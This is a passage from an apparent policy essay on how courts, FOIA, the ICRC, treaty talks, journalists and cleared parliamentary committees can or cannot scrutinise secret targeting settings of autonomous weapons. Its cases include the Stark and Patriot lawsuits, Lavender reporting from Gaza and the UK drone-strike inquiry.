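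Garrett's list of secrets about the Phalanx included its detection range, reaction time, accuracy and probability of a kill, as well as reports of defects that the navy had not yet fixed. Those reports would be useful to an enemy, but they are also the best evidence that a manufacturer had sold a faulty weapon, so the claim of privilege protected the defendants as well as the fleet.

In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corp*, the trial judge dismissed the suit (Burns, 1990). The plaintiff had suggested blacking out secret passages, appointing a special master (an outside expert who assists the court) or holding a trial without a jury, but Burns rejected these options as unworkable. The judge also thought the case raised a political question, because deciding what had caused the deaths would mean assessing the rules of engagement and the crew's response.

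The appeals court upheld the dismissal on state secrets grounds alone. In *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation*, Judge Winter (1991) identified three factual questions: what the weapons were supposed to do, whether the crew had tried to use them, and whether the contractors' negligence had caused them to fail. Nobody could answer these without the design data, the test results and the rules of engagement, all of which were secret. Zuckerbraun had named no other reliable source of evidence, and Winter thought a search would turn up nothing better than "dockside rumor".

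Zuckerbraun also asked for a judge to examine the secret material in private. Winter thought this pointless because any documents on the subjects in Garrett's list were privileged and any others were irrelevant. The argument is logical, but it assumes that everything on those subjects was dangerous to disclose. A private reading could have tested that assumption, and *Reynolds* suggests the test would have been worthwhile.

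Lawrence Bareford and other plaintiffs brought a nearly identical suit in Texas with far better evidence. They produced 2,500 pages, which they said were all public, including eleven congressional reports and sworn statements from the Stark's former captain and two former General Dynamics employees. The government would neither confirm nor deny that any of it was classified. In *Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation*, Judge Higginbotham (1992) accepted that a jury might find problems or even wrongdoing in how the company had built and tested the Phalanx.

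The public evidence was not enough, because it described the gun's general performance, while the plaintiffs had to prove that its designers meant it to stop these missiles in these circumstances, and why it had not. The court added that it would have dismissed the suit even if that evidence had been sufficient, because witnesses who knew secrets might reveal them under cross-examination. Even an objection could be revealing. If the government let a witness discuss one fact but objected to a question about another, listeners could guess that the second was secret.

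In *Bareford*, the government argued that officials could do harm merely by confirming information that was already public. Higginbotham declined to rely on this argument, which he said had "a troubling sweep". Government lawyers also showed the trial judge secret documents in private, with almost no notice to the plaintiffs and no transcript. The appeals court said the plaintiffs should have had a chance to object first, but called the error harmless because its decision did not depend on those documents.

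The navy's investigation had blamed the Stark's captain for failing to recognise the threat, and had also cited poor watchkeeping and a lack of weapon readiness. The contractors might well have won at trial, then, but the courts never decided whether the gun was defective.

### The Patriot's identification software

A later case came even closer to addressing encoded settings. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a navy pilot flying an F/A-18. His widow sued Raytheon, the Patriot's maker, alleging that the system had mistaken the plane for an enemy missile and that the company knew such errors were common.

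The court refused to treat the case as a political question, and the two sides began to exchange evidence. In September 2008 the Army Secretary claimed the privilege over technical data about the Patriot, including the software that classifies the objects its radar detects, and over the battery's rules of engagement and orders. For the imaginary munition, the same claim would cover the classifier and the whole configuration file.

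In *White v. Raytheon Company*, Judge Stearns (2008) agreed that the family could make an initial case from public information, which the Stark plaintiffs had failed to do. But Raytheon needed secret information to prove any part of its intended defence: that the army had set acceptable limits on the system's ability to identify targets, that the army knew about the system's weaknesses and deployed it anyway, and that the accident would not have happened if the crew had followed procedure. Stearns privately read a classified declaration from the Army Secretary, and a week later dismissed the suit because Raytheon could not fairly defend itself.

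A leak of the munition's settings might therefore not save the lawsuit brought by the truck driver's family. The company could argue that its best defence depended on other secrets, such as a test report in which the department had accepted an error rate of 3%. Stearns did at least read something secret, but it was the Secretary's explanation of the danger, and no lawyer for the family could dispute it.

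### Requesting the configuration file

A suit under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) avoids most of these barriers. Anyone may ask a federal agency for a record, and a refusal counts as an injury that allows the requester to sue. The court has to decide only whether the agency may withhold the document, without judging the strike or awarding damages.

FOIA covers records in any format that an agency has created or obtained and that it controls. A configuration file on a Pentagon server seems to qualify. Courts have disagreed about whether software programs count as records, but a table of thresholds and coordinates is closer to data than to a program, and it documents a decision about how to use force. If only a contractor holds the file, the requester may have trouble showing that the department controls it.

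Being a record does not get the file released, because several of FOIA's exemptions could apply:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and would probably be enough for the permitted area, the threshold and the harm ceiling.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. One such statute lets the Secretary of Defense withhold some technical data with military uses, even if it is unclassified.
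- Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, such as a company's classifier.
- Exemption 5 protects some internal advice and deliberation, such as a memo debating whether to choose 0.90 or 0.95.

Agencies once also withheld unclassified operational details by reading Exemption 2, which covers internal personnel rules, broadly. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a resident near a naval base in Washington State wanted maps showing how far an explosion there could spread. The Supreme Court held that Exemption 2 did not cover them. The Navy now has to classify such distances or find another exemption.

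In 1974, Congress expressly authorized judges to read classified records in private when reviewing an agency's refusal to release them. Judges use this power sparingly and usually defer to officials' predictions of harm from disclosure. But agencies must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. For the imaginary munition, a judge might order an agency to release the names of the settings with every value blacked out. The public would then learn from the words "ceiling on expected civilian harm" that the ceiling existed, which is the first of the five tests.

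An agency can refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, but this answer becomes harder to defend once officials have discussed the subject in public.

In September 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled on a secret Justice Department memo about the legality of the boat strikes, which by then had killed 234 people. The government had said that national security prevented it from releasing its legal justification, according to ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026). Engelmayer rejected claims that the memo was protected as internal deliberation or as a lawyer's advice, Klasfeld's *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (2026) reports. He found that the Pentagon had treated the memo as its "effective law and policy", as quoted in the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo Secret*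 (2026). He gave the government two weeks to produce the memo for private review and left open whether it was protected as advice to the President.

Under the "working law" principle, an agency cannot withhold a document as mere advice if it follows that document as a rule. This might help someone requesting a memo that told every programme office to read "reasonable certainty" as 0.95. The department could not withhold the memo as deliberation, but it could still withhold the number as classified.

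### Three sets of strike rules

Requesters have had some success with general rules. Three consecutive Presidents each adopted secret rules for strikes on suspected terrorists outside conventional war zones, and the public eventually got redacted copies of all three sets.

| Rules | Adopted | Released | Delay | How they came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's Presidential Policy Guidance | 22 May 2013 | 5 August 2016 | 1,171 days, or about 38 months | ACLU lawsuit |
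| Trump's Principles, Standards, and Procedures | October 2017 | 30 April 2021 | About 42 months | Lawsuits by the ACLU and the New York Times |
| Biden's Presidential Policy Memorandum | October 2022 | End of June 2023 | Just under 9 months | New York Times lawsuit |

The delays depended on politics as well as law. The Biden administration released the Trump rules about three months after taking office, when it had already suspended them. People outside government could not read two of the three sets of rules until years after commanders had begun to apply them. The Biden rules came out while they were still in force, but CBS News reported in February 2025 that the new Trump administration had loosened the limits on strikes, so the 2022 text may no longer describe the rules commanders follow.

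The 2017 rules required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, but allowed exceptions. Charlie Savage reported in the *New York Times* that Biden's officials found that the separate plans for individual countries often kept near certainty for women and children but required only "reasonable certainty" for adult men. In software, these two standards would be two confidence thresholds. Someone who read only the released rules would have known that exceptions were possible, but not that the less protective standard was common.

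### An Israeli court declines to look

Israel's Supreme Court is much more willing than American courts to hear challenges to military conduct, and in 2018 it had a chance to see secret rules of engagement. That March, Palestinians in Gaza began mass protests along the border fence, and Israeli soldiers fired live ammunition at some of the protesters. The human rights group Yesh Din and others challenged the rules for opening fire (HCJ 3003/18), and the court heard the case together with a similar petition from Adalah and Al Mezan.

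The state kept the text of the rules secret but said they allowed live fire only as a last resort, against a violent riot that posed a real and imminent danger to life or limb. Soldiers could then aim at the legs of people leading or inciting the riot. The state also offered to show the judges the rules and supporting intelligence in private, without the petitioners or their lawyers present.

The petitioners refused to let the court rely on secret evidence, which Israeli courts generally cannot do in such a case without the petitioner's consent. If the groups had agreed, the judges might have upheld the rules based on material the groups could not answer. Refusing meant that the court would presume the army had acted lawfully, and the groups would have to overcome that presumption with public evidence.

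On 14 May 2018, while judgment on the petitions was pending, soldiers killed about 60 people. On 24 May, three judges unanimously dismissed the petitions. They accepted that the rules, as the state had described them, were lawful, and left particular shootings to the army's own inquiries. If the judges had read the rules in private, they could have checked whether the state's description was accurate, but not whether soldiers at the fence were following the rules.

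### Closed hearings and special advocates

Britain partly addresses the petitioners' dilemma through the Justice and Security Act 2013, which allows closed hearings in ordinary civil cases. In these hearings, the judge considers secret evidence without the other side present. A special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance, represents the excluded party's interests and can see the evidence, cross-examine the government's witnesses and argue for more of the material to be disclosed.

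After reading the secret evidence, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the excluded party without permission. In the *White* case, an advocate could have argued to the judge that the Army Secretary was exaggerating the danger of disclosure, but could not have asked an engineer advising the family what a line in the Patriot's software meant. Special advocates have long complained that they have no practical way to call their own experts, which would be a serious handicap in a dispute about a classifier.

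Closed hearings can affect military policy. Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, challenged the government's approval of arms sales to Saudi Arabia, whose aircraft were bombing Yemen. The High Court heard secret evidence on how British officials assessed the air strikes and ruled for the government in 2017. In 2019, the Court of Appeal found that ministers had acted unlawfully because they had never tried to decide whether past Saudi strikes had broken the law of war. The court did not decide that question itself. The government then made the assessment, called the possible violations isolated incidents, and resumed approving sales. A second challenge failed in 2023.

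British judges used secret evidence to check whether ministers had asked the right question. They could do the same for the imaginary munition and, for example, require the defence ministry to test the classifier on civilian trucks before approving a threshold.

### Whether a judge could assess the settings

Judges can rule on software without being engineers. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered whether a breath-testing machine was reliable enough to be used in convicting drunk drivers. The judges' task was manageable because experts for both sides could examine the machine's source code and dispute each other's findings. The experts found an error that could affect some results, and the court accepted the machine in general but ordered a correction.

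A judge who had the munition's configuration file and help from an expert with a security clearance could settle some disputes fairly easily, such as whether the file's distance limits matched the rules of engagement, whether the department had approved that version of the file, and whether the munition would still have attacked the truck under the old threshold of 0.95.

The judge would have much more trouble deciding whether 0.90 was too low. An expert could estimate how many more civilian trucks the software would accept at 0.90 than at 0.95, but no statute sets a limit on that number, and the law of war requires comparing the harm to civilians with the military advantage of each attack. Under *Jaber*, an American judge would probably leave that comparison to the President and Congress.

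## The Red Cross, treaty bodies and the press

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) can ask an army about a confidence threshold without bringing a lawsuit or waiting for someone to be hurt. States have tasked it with working for the faithful application of the law of war, and it may raise any question with any party to a conflict, though the party does not have to answer.

The ICRC's firm legal rights mostly concern prisoners. In wars between states, the Geneva Conventions let its delegates visit prisoners of war and interned civilians and speak to them without witnesses. In civil wars, the ICRC may only offer its services. No treaty lets delegates read rules of engagement or open a weapon's configuration file. Even the right to visit depends on the state's cooperation. Israel stopped ICRC visits to Palestinian detainees after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and the ICRC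 could only protest and keep asking for access.

The Red Cross does much of its work with armed forces before fighting begins. Its staff, some of them former officers, train commanders and military lawyers and encourage them to build the law of armed conflict into doctrine, exercises and orders. They also advise on rules of engagement, as they did for the Sanremo handbook. An adviser can warn that a model rule is ambiguous but may never learn which version an army adopts.

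During a war, Red Cross delegates collect accounts from survivors and take concerns to commanders in private. If the imaginary loitering munition killed a truck driver, a delegate could ask whether the software had accepted civilian trucks as targets before and what threshold it used. The commander might raise the threshold, explain it or decline to discuss it, and the public would probably not hear about the conversation.

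### What confidentiality buys and costs

An army that showed the ICRC a secret file would have little reason to fear seeing it in court, an assurance few other outsiders can give. In 1999, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled in the *Simić* case that a former ICRC interpreter could not testify about information learned on the job. The International Criminal Court's rules later included a similar protection.

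An army still has reasons to hesitate before showing the ICRC its encoded settings. The ICRC works on both sides of a front line, so a delegate who knows the boundary of the permitted area may meet the enemy's commanders the following week. American classification rules would also generally stop an officer from giving a SECRET file to a delegate without a clearance. There is no public record of any state sharing these settings with the ICRC, though confidentiality would hide it if one had.

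The ICRC can go public, but its policy, published in 2005, sets four conditions. The violations must be major and repeated, or likely to be repeated. Delegates must have seen them or have reliable, verifiable sources. Private efforts must have failed, and publicity must be in the interest of the people affected. A threshold that looks too low would be unlikely to meet even the first condition, since a risky setting is not in itself a violation.

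Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq shows how this confidentiality can keep abuse from the public. ICRC delegates visited in October 2003, found prisoners held naked in dark cells, broke off the visit and demanded an explanation from the American authorities. In February 2004 the ICRC gave the coalition a confidential report on its treatment of prisoners. The public learned of the abuse only in late April, when CBS broadcast soldiers' photographs. The ICRC's report became public because someone leaked it to the *Wall Street Journal*.

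The same trade-off applies to settings. Suppose an army lowers the munition's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90. It could refuse to tell the ICRC, tell it and persuade the delegates that the change was reasonable, or tell it and ignore their objections. The ICRC would stay silent in all three cases, so the public could infer nothing from its silence. If the ICRC spoke out whenever an army ignored its objections, its silence would become informative, but armies that expected objections would stop showing it anything. The ICRC might also lose access to prisoners, who have more at stake than the public does.

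### The limits the ICRC wants

The ICRC is far more open about what it thinks the law should require. *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* (2026), which updates a 2025 position paper, starts from the fact that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place of a strike. Commanders therefore have to judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC argues that they can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons, and the imaginary munition would meet only some of those restrictions.

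| Limit the ICRC wants | The imaginary munition |
|---|---|
| No weapons that target people | Complies, since it lists only vehicles |
| Only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars | Complies, but adding pickup trucks would break the limit |
| Use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent | Fails if civilian trucks use the roads in the area |
| Limits on duration, area and number of strikes | Has a time window and a boundary, though 96 square kilometres may be too large |
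| Supervision, timely intervention and deactivation | Probably complies, if someone is watching the radio link and can call off an attack |

The third limit would make the munition's ceiling of 0.5 expected deaths almost redundant, because no civilians should be nearby. The ICRC also holds that technical features such as self-deactivation do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. By the same reasoning, a commander who loaded the ceiling into the software would still have to look for a family in the cellar.

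The treaty restrictions on the ICRC's list all concern what the weapons' settings should be. The list does not include a right for outsiders to read those settings, so an army could adopt every restriction and still keep its settings secret.

### Legal reviews of weapons

A munition's legal review is the official document most likely to discuss its error rate in legal terms. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties. The United States and Israel are not, but American policy has required such reviews since 1974.

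Government insiders carry out the legal reviews of new weapons. In the United States, lawyers from the military service acquiring the weapon do this, and in Britain, military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre do. Sweden has a standing delegation that also includes technical and medical experts. Many parties to Additional Protocol I have no known review procedure.

States seldom publish the results of their weapons reviews. A useful review of the munition would have to discuss how often the classifier accepts civilian trucks as targets. The army would call that rate secret, and the manufacturer might call it a trade secret. Governments also tend to treat reviews as confidential legal advice, and a review that recorded doubts would help anyone who later accused the government of a war crime.

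The ICRC's *Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) accepts most of this. Article 84 of the protocol requires parties to share the laws and regulations they adopt to apply it, and the guide reads this as covering their review procedures. According to the guide, states have no duty to publish a review's findings or show them to other states. Each state decides who may see its records, though the guide asks it to consider the value of being open with other branches of government, outside experts and the public.

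Some legal reviews of weapons become public. In 1997 the *Army Lawyer*, the US Army's legal journal, printed one that found a combat shotgun lawful. Publishing it probably revealed little of military value, because how a shotgun works is common knowledge. Congress also receives reports on legal reviews of cyber weapons. States compare their review methods too. In April 2024, experts from eight countries, including the United States and Britain, met in Sydney to discuss reviews of autonomous weapons.

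A state can also make a review out of date by changing the weapon. The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again after a modification that alters how it functions or what effects it has, and specifically after a change that affects how an autonomous weapon selects or engages targets. In the earlier example, lowering the munition's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 tripled the rate of wrongly accepted civilian trucks. On the ICRC's reading, that change seems to call for a new review, unless the first one already covered 0.90.

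If the lawyers instead approved a range of values, say from 0.90 to 0.99, they would have to make sure the weapon was lawful at 0.90, since a crew could choose that value on any day. An outsider who learned only that the weapon had passed review would not know which value the lawyers had considered.

Moving the permitted area for a new mission looks more like using the weapon than modifying it, so it would rarely lead to a new review. But the earlier example with civilian trucks showed that the area can affect the result at least as much as the threshold. The lawyers who review a weapon consider its normal or expected use, and a different lawyer advises the commander on the actual mission. An overseer would need both opinions to know whether anyone had considered the threshold and the area together.

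### Transparency in the Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

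A state could have followed every line of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from that December, without showing a setting, a review or an investigation to anyone outside its government. Under the draft, states should carry out legal reviews and also review modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon selects and engages targets. The draft encouraged a "voluntary exchange" of review practices, subject to national security and trade secrets. States would also have to maintain "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate possible violations.

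The later July draft was somewhat more promising. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph in it that required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability matters most to an overseer, because if a weapon records which settings it used, an inspector can ask for those records.

The chair was already removing language that some governments disliked. In an automatic transcript of the 3 September session, included in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair says that one paragraph now contains only what is needed, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The chair also replaced words such as "substantially" with "material" to reduce ambiguity, but an army could dispute the meaning of either word to avoid reviewing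 a new threshold.

Larger cuts followed on the last day. *The Washington Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats had pushed through the removal of several safeguards, including a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Tan's (2026) summary of the same report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, adds that the words "predictable" and "reliable" were also removed. States made the changes in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and no civil society observers in the room. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. Outsiders therefore learned how states had weakened the text from three people who talked to the newspaper and from documents it had seen, which is much the same way they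 learn about targeting rules.

The group adopted its report by consensus that night. An automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental" at a later meeting. At the same meeting, Austria complained about deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes, and Russia said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules.

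Those states tried to start negotiations at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding agreement, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text was cut back during the final night. By about two in the morning, the promise of a treaty was gone, but the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

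The expert group has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The outcome will not give outsiders access to encoded settings before 2029 at the earliest. The new mandate leaves the instrument's contents open, so a state could still propose a duty to keep records or disclose them.

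The CCW already contains a precedent for later disclosure. Its 1996 amended protocol on mines requires armies to record where they lay them. After active hostilities end, armies must give the other side and the UN Secretary-General the records for areas they no longer control, though they may hold some back for security reasons while either side still occupies the other's territory. The ICRC describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since a person or vehicle sets them off without any further decision by the user, and a minefield record is roughly a record of such a weapon's permitted area.

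The comparison is imperfect because armies hand over minefield maps when the mines can still kill people, while a munition that has disarmed itself is much less dangerous. The case for releasing its settings would rest on accountability, which has persuaded fewer governments. But the mines protocol shows that states can agree to record where a weapon may kill and to disclose those records once the military need has passed.

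The UN General Assembly offers another route, since a majority there can adopt a resolution over Russian or American objections. Resolution 79/62, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, called for two days of consultations on autonomous weapons. It did not call on states to disclose how they configure these weapons, and such resolutions are not binding. In June, the ICRC (2026) called for a further resolution to stress the urgency of negotiations. The Assembly could also set up voluntary reporting, as it did in 1991 with a register of international arms transfers. States might report their review procedures that way, but few seem likely to volunteer a threshold.

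The United States has promoted its own voluntary text, a 2023 political declaration on military AI that dozens of states have endorsed. Like Directive 3000.09, it calls for methods and documentation that each state's "relevant defense personnel" can audit, but it gives no one else a right to examine them.

### Lavender and the limit of 20

Journalists have told the public more about the actual numbers than any treaty body has. In 2015, *The Intercept* published leaked American documents on drone strikes, which showed that forces had 60 days to carry out a strike once they had approval. The source, former intelligence analyst Daniel Hale, later received a 45-month prison sentence.

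The most detailed recent disclosures concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner *Local Call*. Its sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, described Lavender, a system that used machine learning to score people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because people still ordered the strikes, but it used at least one similar setting, the score above which a person became a possible target.

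According to the officers, the system had marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found the system was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved its wide use. After that, officers spent around 20 seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man. One officer said that on days with too few targets, they attacked people with lower scores.

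The error rate is less precise than it looks. The article does not give the exact size of the sample. If staff had checked 300 names and found 30 mistakes, the usual 95% margin would be

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 300) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.034

Across all 37,000 names, this would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people were wrongly marked. That range assumes the cut-off score stayed the same. If officers lowered it on quiet days, as one of them said, the check from the second week would probably understate the errors among names added later.

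The officers also said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identified militants or predicted whether someone was one. It said that its information systems were "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process", that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that it did not carry out strikes when the expected civilian harm was excessive.

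Patrick Kingsley and colleagues at the *New York Times* published a second investigation on 26 December 2024, based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. They reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars, many strikes had gone ahead only if officers expected no civilian harm, though officers could sometimes risk up to five civilian lives. A second order, on 8 October, let all strikes combined endanger up to 500 civilians a day, and the military dropped that cap two days later.

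The reporters also found that officers often estimated how many civilians were in a building with a crude model based on mobile phone use across the wider neighbourhood. The accuracy of these estimates matters as much as the limit, because if the model put 15 people in a building that held 40, officers could approve a strike under the limit of 20 and kill all 40.

The military told the *Times* that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods in a war hardly comparable with others. This reply was more informative than the one to *+972* because it confirmed the change, but the military did not disclose the new rules.

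### What late disclosure can do

The two investigations agree on the most important number, an early limit of about 20 civilians for many strikes, and the *Times* had records as well as interviews. Some of the same officers may have spoken to both, so the investigations may not be fully independent. The 90% accuracy figure is weaker, because it rests on *+972*'s sources and nobody has published the test. Readers also can't settle the dispute about what Lavender does. An officer described a score that decides who becomes a target, while the military described a database for analysts. Both could be describing the same software, depending on how carefully the analysts checked its results.

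Even so, the press uncovered more than the Israeli human rights groups did. The Supreme Court dismissed the groups' case in 2018 without reading the rules for opening fire. Readers of the press reports learned that a numerical limit existed, roughly what it was, when it had changed and which officers could use it.

They learned this late. The *+972* article on Lavender appeared 179 days after the order of 7 October, and the *Times* investigation 446 days after it. *+972* had reported in November 2023 that the army had loosened its limits, but in less detail. According to the *Times*, the military tightened some of its rules that same month, amid an international outcry, and halved the limit for some strikes on low-ranking militants. Few people outside the military knew the limit then, so the visible scale of the deaths seems to have contributed more to the change than any disclosure of the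 number.

What reporters learn also depends on who decides to talk. An officer troubled by a limit of 20 has a reason to call a journalist and can remember the figure. An engineer who lowered a threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 may see nothing wrong with it, and if the weapon selects its own targets, there may be no analysts to notice the change. As armies automate more of the process, fewer people may know enough to leak anything.

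Late disclosure is most useful when someone with formal powers uses it. After December 2024, an Israeli legislator could ask for the order of 7 October by its date instead of "the rules of engagement" in general.

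## Review by people with security clearances

A legislator who learns from a newspaper that a secret limit exists still needs someone who is allowed to read it. Cleared review assigns the reading to people with security clearances who work outside the chain of command, so the commanders whose orders they examine cannot direct them. These reviewers could see a confidence threshold while crews are using it, or before crews receive it.

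### Reading, questioning and testing

A reviewer could learn from documents that the hypothetical munition's limit on expected civilian deaths had risen from 0.5 to 5 between March and April, and could find out who raised it and why by questioning officials. The reviewer would have to run the software to establish how many more attacks the new limit would permit, and in what kind of town.

Questioning can help even when the answers stay secret. Giving reasons publicly tends to improve official decisions and deter abuse, and Deeks (2019), in *Secret Reason-Giving*, argues that requiring officials to give reasons in secret can have some of the same benefits. An officer who must explain to a cleared outsider why a threshold of 0.90 is high enough has to have a reason for it, and a later reviewer can compare that reason with what happened. This works only if the outsider knows enough to reject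 a bad answer.

Review by people with security clearances adds little to the risk of a leak when many people already know the secret. Reviewers can also start before anyone has been hurt, which a court generally cannot do. The review team can include engineers, while a senator reading alone in a secure room has none to consult.

One objection is that the executive controls access. It grants clearances, decides who meets the need-to-know rule, and can reverse either decision. Even a reviewer with a strong legal right to documents has to know what to ask for.

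Reviewers may also come to share the outlook of the people they review. The best-qualified candidates have often served in the armed forces or worked for a contractor. As reviewers, they work with officials who can describe every rocket launcher the munition destroyed, and they seldom meet the family of a truck driver it killed by mistake. After a few years, an error rate of 3% could seem normal to them. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether this had happened, because they could not see the evidence behind the reviewers' conclusions.

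The remaining objection is that reviewers cannot tell the public what they found. If the department ignores their warning about the ceiling, the reviewers can alert a committee of Congress or resign, but they can't publicly explain why they resigned. The public may then be worse off than with no review, because the department can truthfully announce that independent experts have examined the weapon.

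### Secrecy surrogates

Deeks (2020) partly answers these objections in *Secrecy Surrogates*. Deeks thinks the usual outside checks on secrecy, namely congressional committees, courts and leakers, are all weak, and adds technology companies, American states and cities, and foreign allies to the list. These groups know a great deal about some secret operations because the government needs their help with them.

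For the munition, the obvious surrogates are the company that trained the classifier and an ally whose territory the launch crew uses. The company can learn how often its own software mistakes a civilian truck for a launcher without anyone's permission. The ally could refuse to host the crew until it had seen the no-strike circles around the hospitals. Both have their own interests, so they are less likely than a retired general to see the matter as the department does. They can also object in private, without revealing secrets.

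Deeks acknowledges that surrogates can check the executive only while it needs their cooperation. A company with three competitors has little bargaining power, and it may want the next contract more than a higher threshold. Patel has a similar doubt about relying on technology companies. Allies also vary as checks; the Dutch, for example, had to rely on an American estimate of civilian harm at Hawija. Surrogates also do little to inform the public, which doesn't learn of objections made in private.

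### The papers a British committee could not see

On 21 August 2015, a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, and two other people in the same vehicle in the Raqqa area of Syria. Britain had never used a drone to kill a terrorist outside a military campaign. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose nine members come from both houses and routinely see highly classified material, decided to examine the intelligence behind the strike.

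The strike was part of a continuing operation, which put it outside the normal remit of the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament. Prime Minister David Cameron agreed to an inquiry only into the threat that Khan had posed. According to the committee's report, *UK Lethal Drone Strikes in Syria* (2017), members received two assessments by MI5, the domestic security service, and 25 of the intelligence reports behind them. They also asked for material on targeting procedures and possible harm to bystanders, but officials refused because Cameron's terms did not cover those subjects.

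Officials also withheld a submission to the Foreign Secretary dated 1 April 2015, which the committee considered the central document in the decision. They assured members that MI5's March assessment contained all the same information. The committee replied that "oversight and scrutiny depend on primary evidence" and that, without the submission, it could not be sure it had the full facts. Senator Rounds had been content with briefings on the American cyber directive, but these members had read enough original documents to know that summaries can omit important details.

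One omission they found was in the MI5 assessments. In March, government terrorism analysts had advised that killing both Khan and an associate, Junaid Hussain, would significantly disrupt their plots, but that killing only one of them would not. The July assessment no longer tied the disruption to killing both men, and the committee saw no explanation for the change. A briefer could easily have left this out, but anyone who read both assessments could notice it. Similarly, a reviewer with two months of the munition's configuration files could compare them and find a lowered threshold.

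The refusal to discuss bystanders exposed a gap in oversight between two committees. In a press release, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament (2017) explained that the government regarded harm to bystanders as a military matter. The defence committee might expect to examine it, but the government could deny that committee the related intelligence, so the Intelligence and Security Committee's members feared that "this matter will go unscrutinised". A ceiling on expected civilian deaths could go unexamined for the same reason. It is a military setting, but nobody can judge the estimates it depends on without knowing what intelligence officers thought was in a target building.

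The committee finished its report in December 2016 and received the government's redaction requests on 12 April 2017. It would normally have spent several weeks disputing them, but six days later Theresa May, by then prime minister, announced plans for an early election. To publish before Parliament dissolved, members accepted every redaction. The report came out 20 months after the strike. The government had promised to respond to the committee's reports within 60 days, but *When will the government respond to the Intelligence and Security Committee's report* (Defty, 2019) found that it had still not replied in detail two years later.

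The inquiry did not establish how Britain had weighed the lives of the other people in the vehicle. But the committee told the public which papers ministers had withheld from it, so a later inquiry can request the 1 April submission by date.

### Canada's right to a reason

Canada created a similar body in 2017, the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, whose members hold security clearances. The Department of Justice Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2024) gives the committee a right of access to information, with exceptions. A minister may refuse to provide "special operational information" if providing it would injure national security. That category includes plans for military operations in an armed conflict, so it would probably cover the munition's permitted area and time window.

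The minister has to give both the committee and a separate body of expert reviewers the reasons for a refusal. Under this rule, Senator Kerrey, who got several conflicting explanations of why he could not see the American nuclear target list, would at least have had one official reason to dispute.

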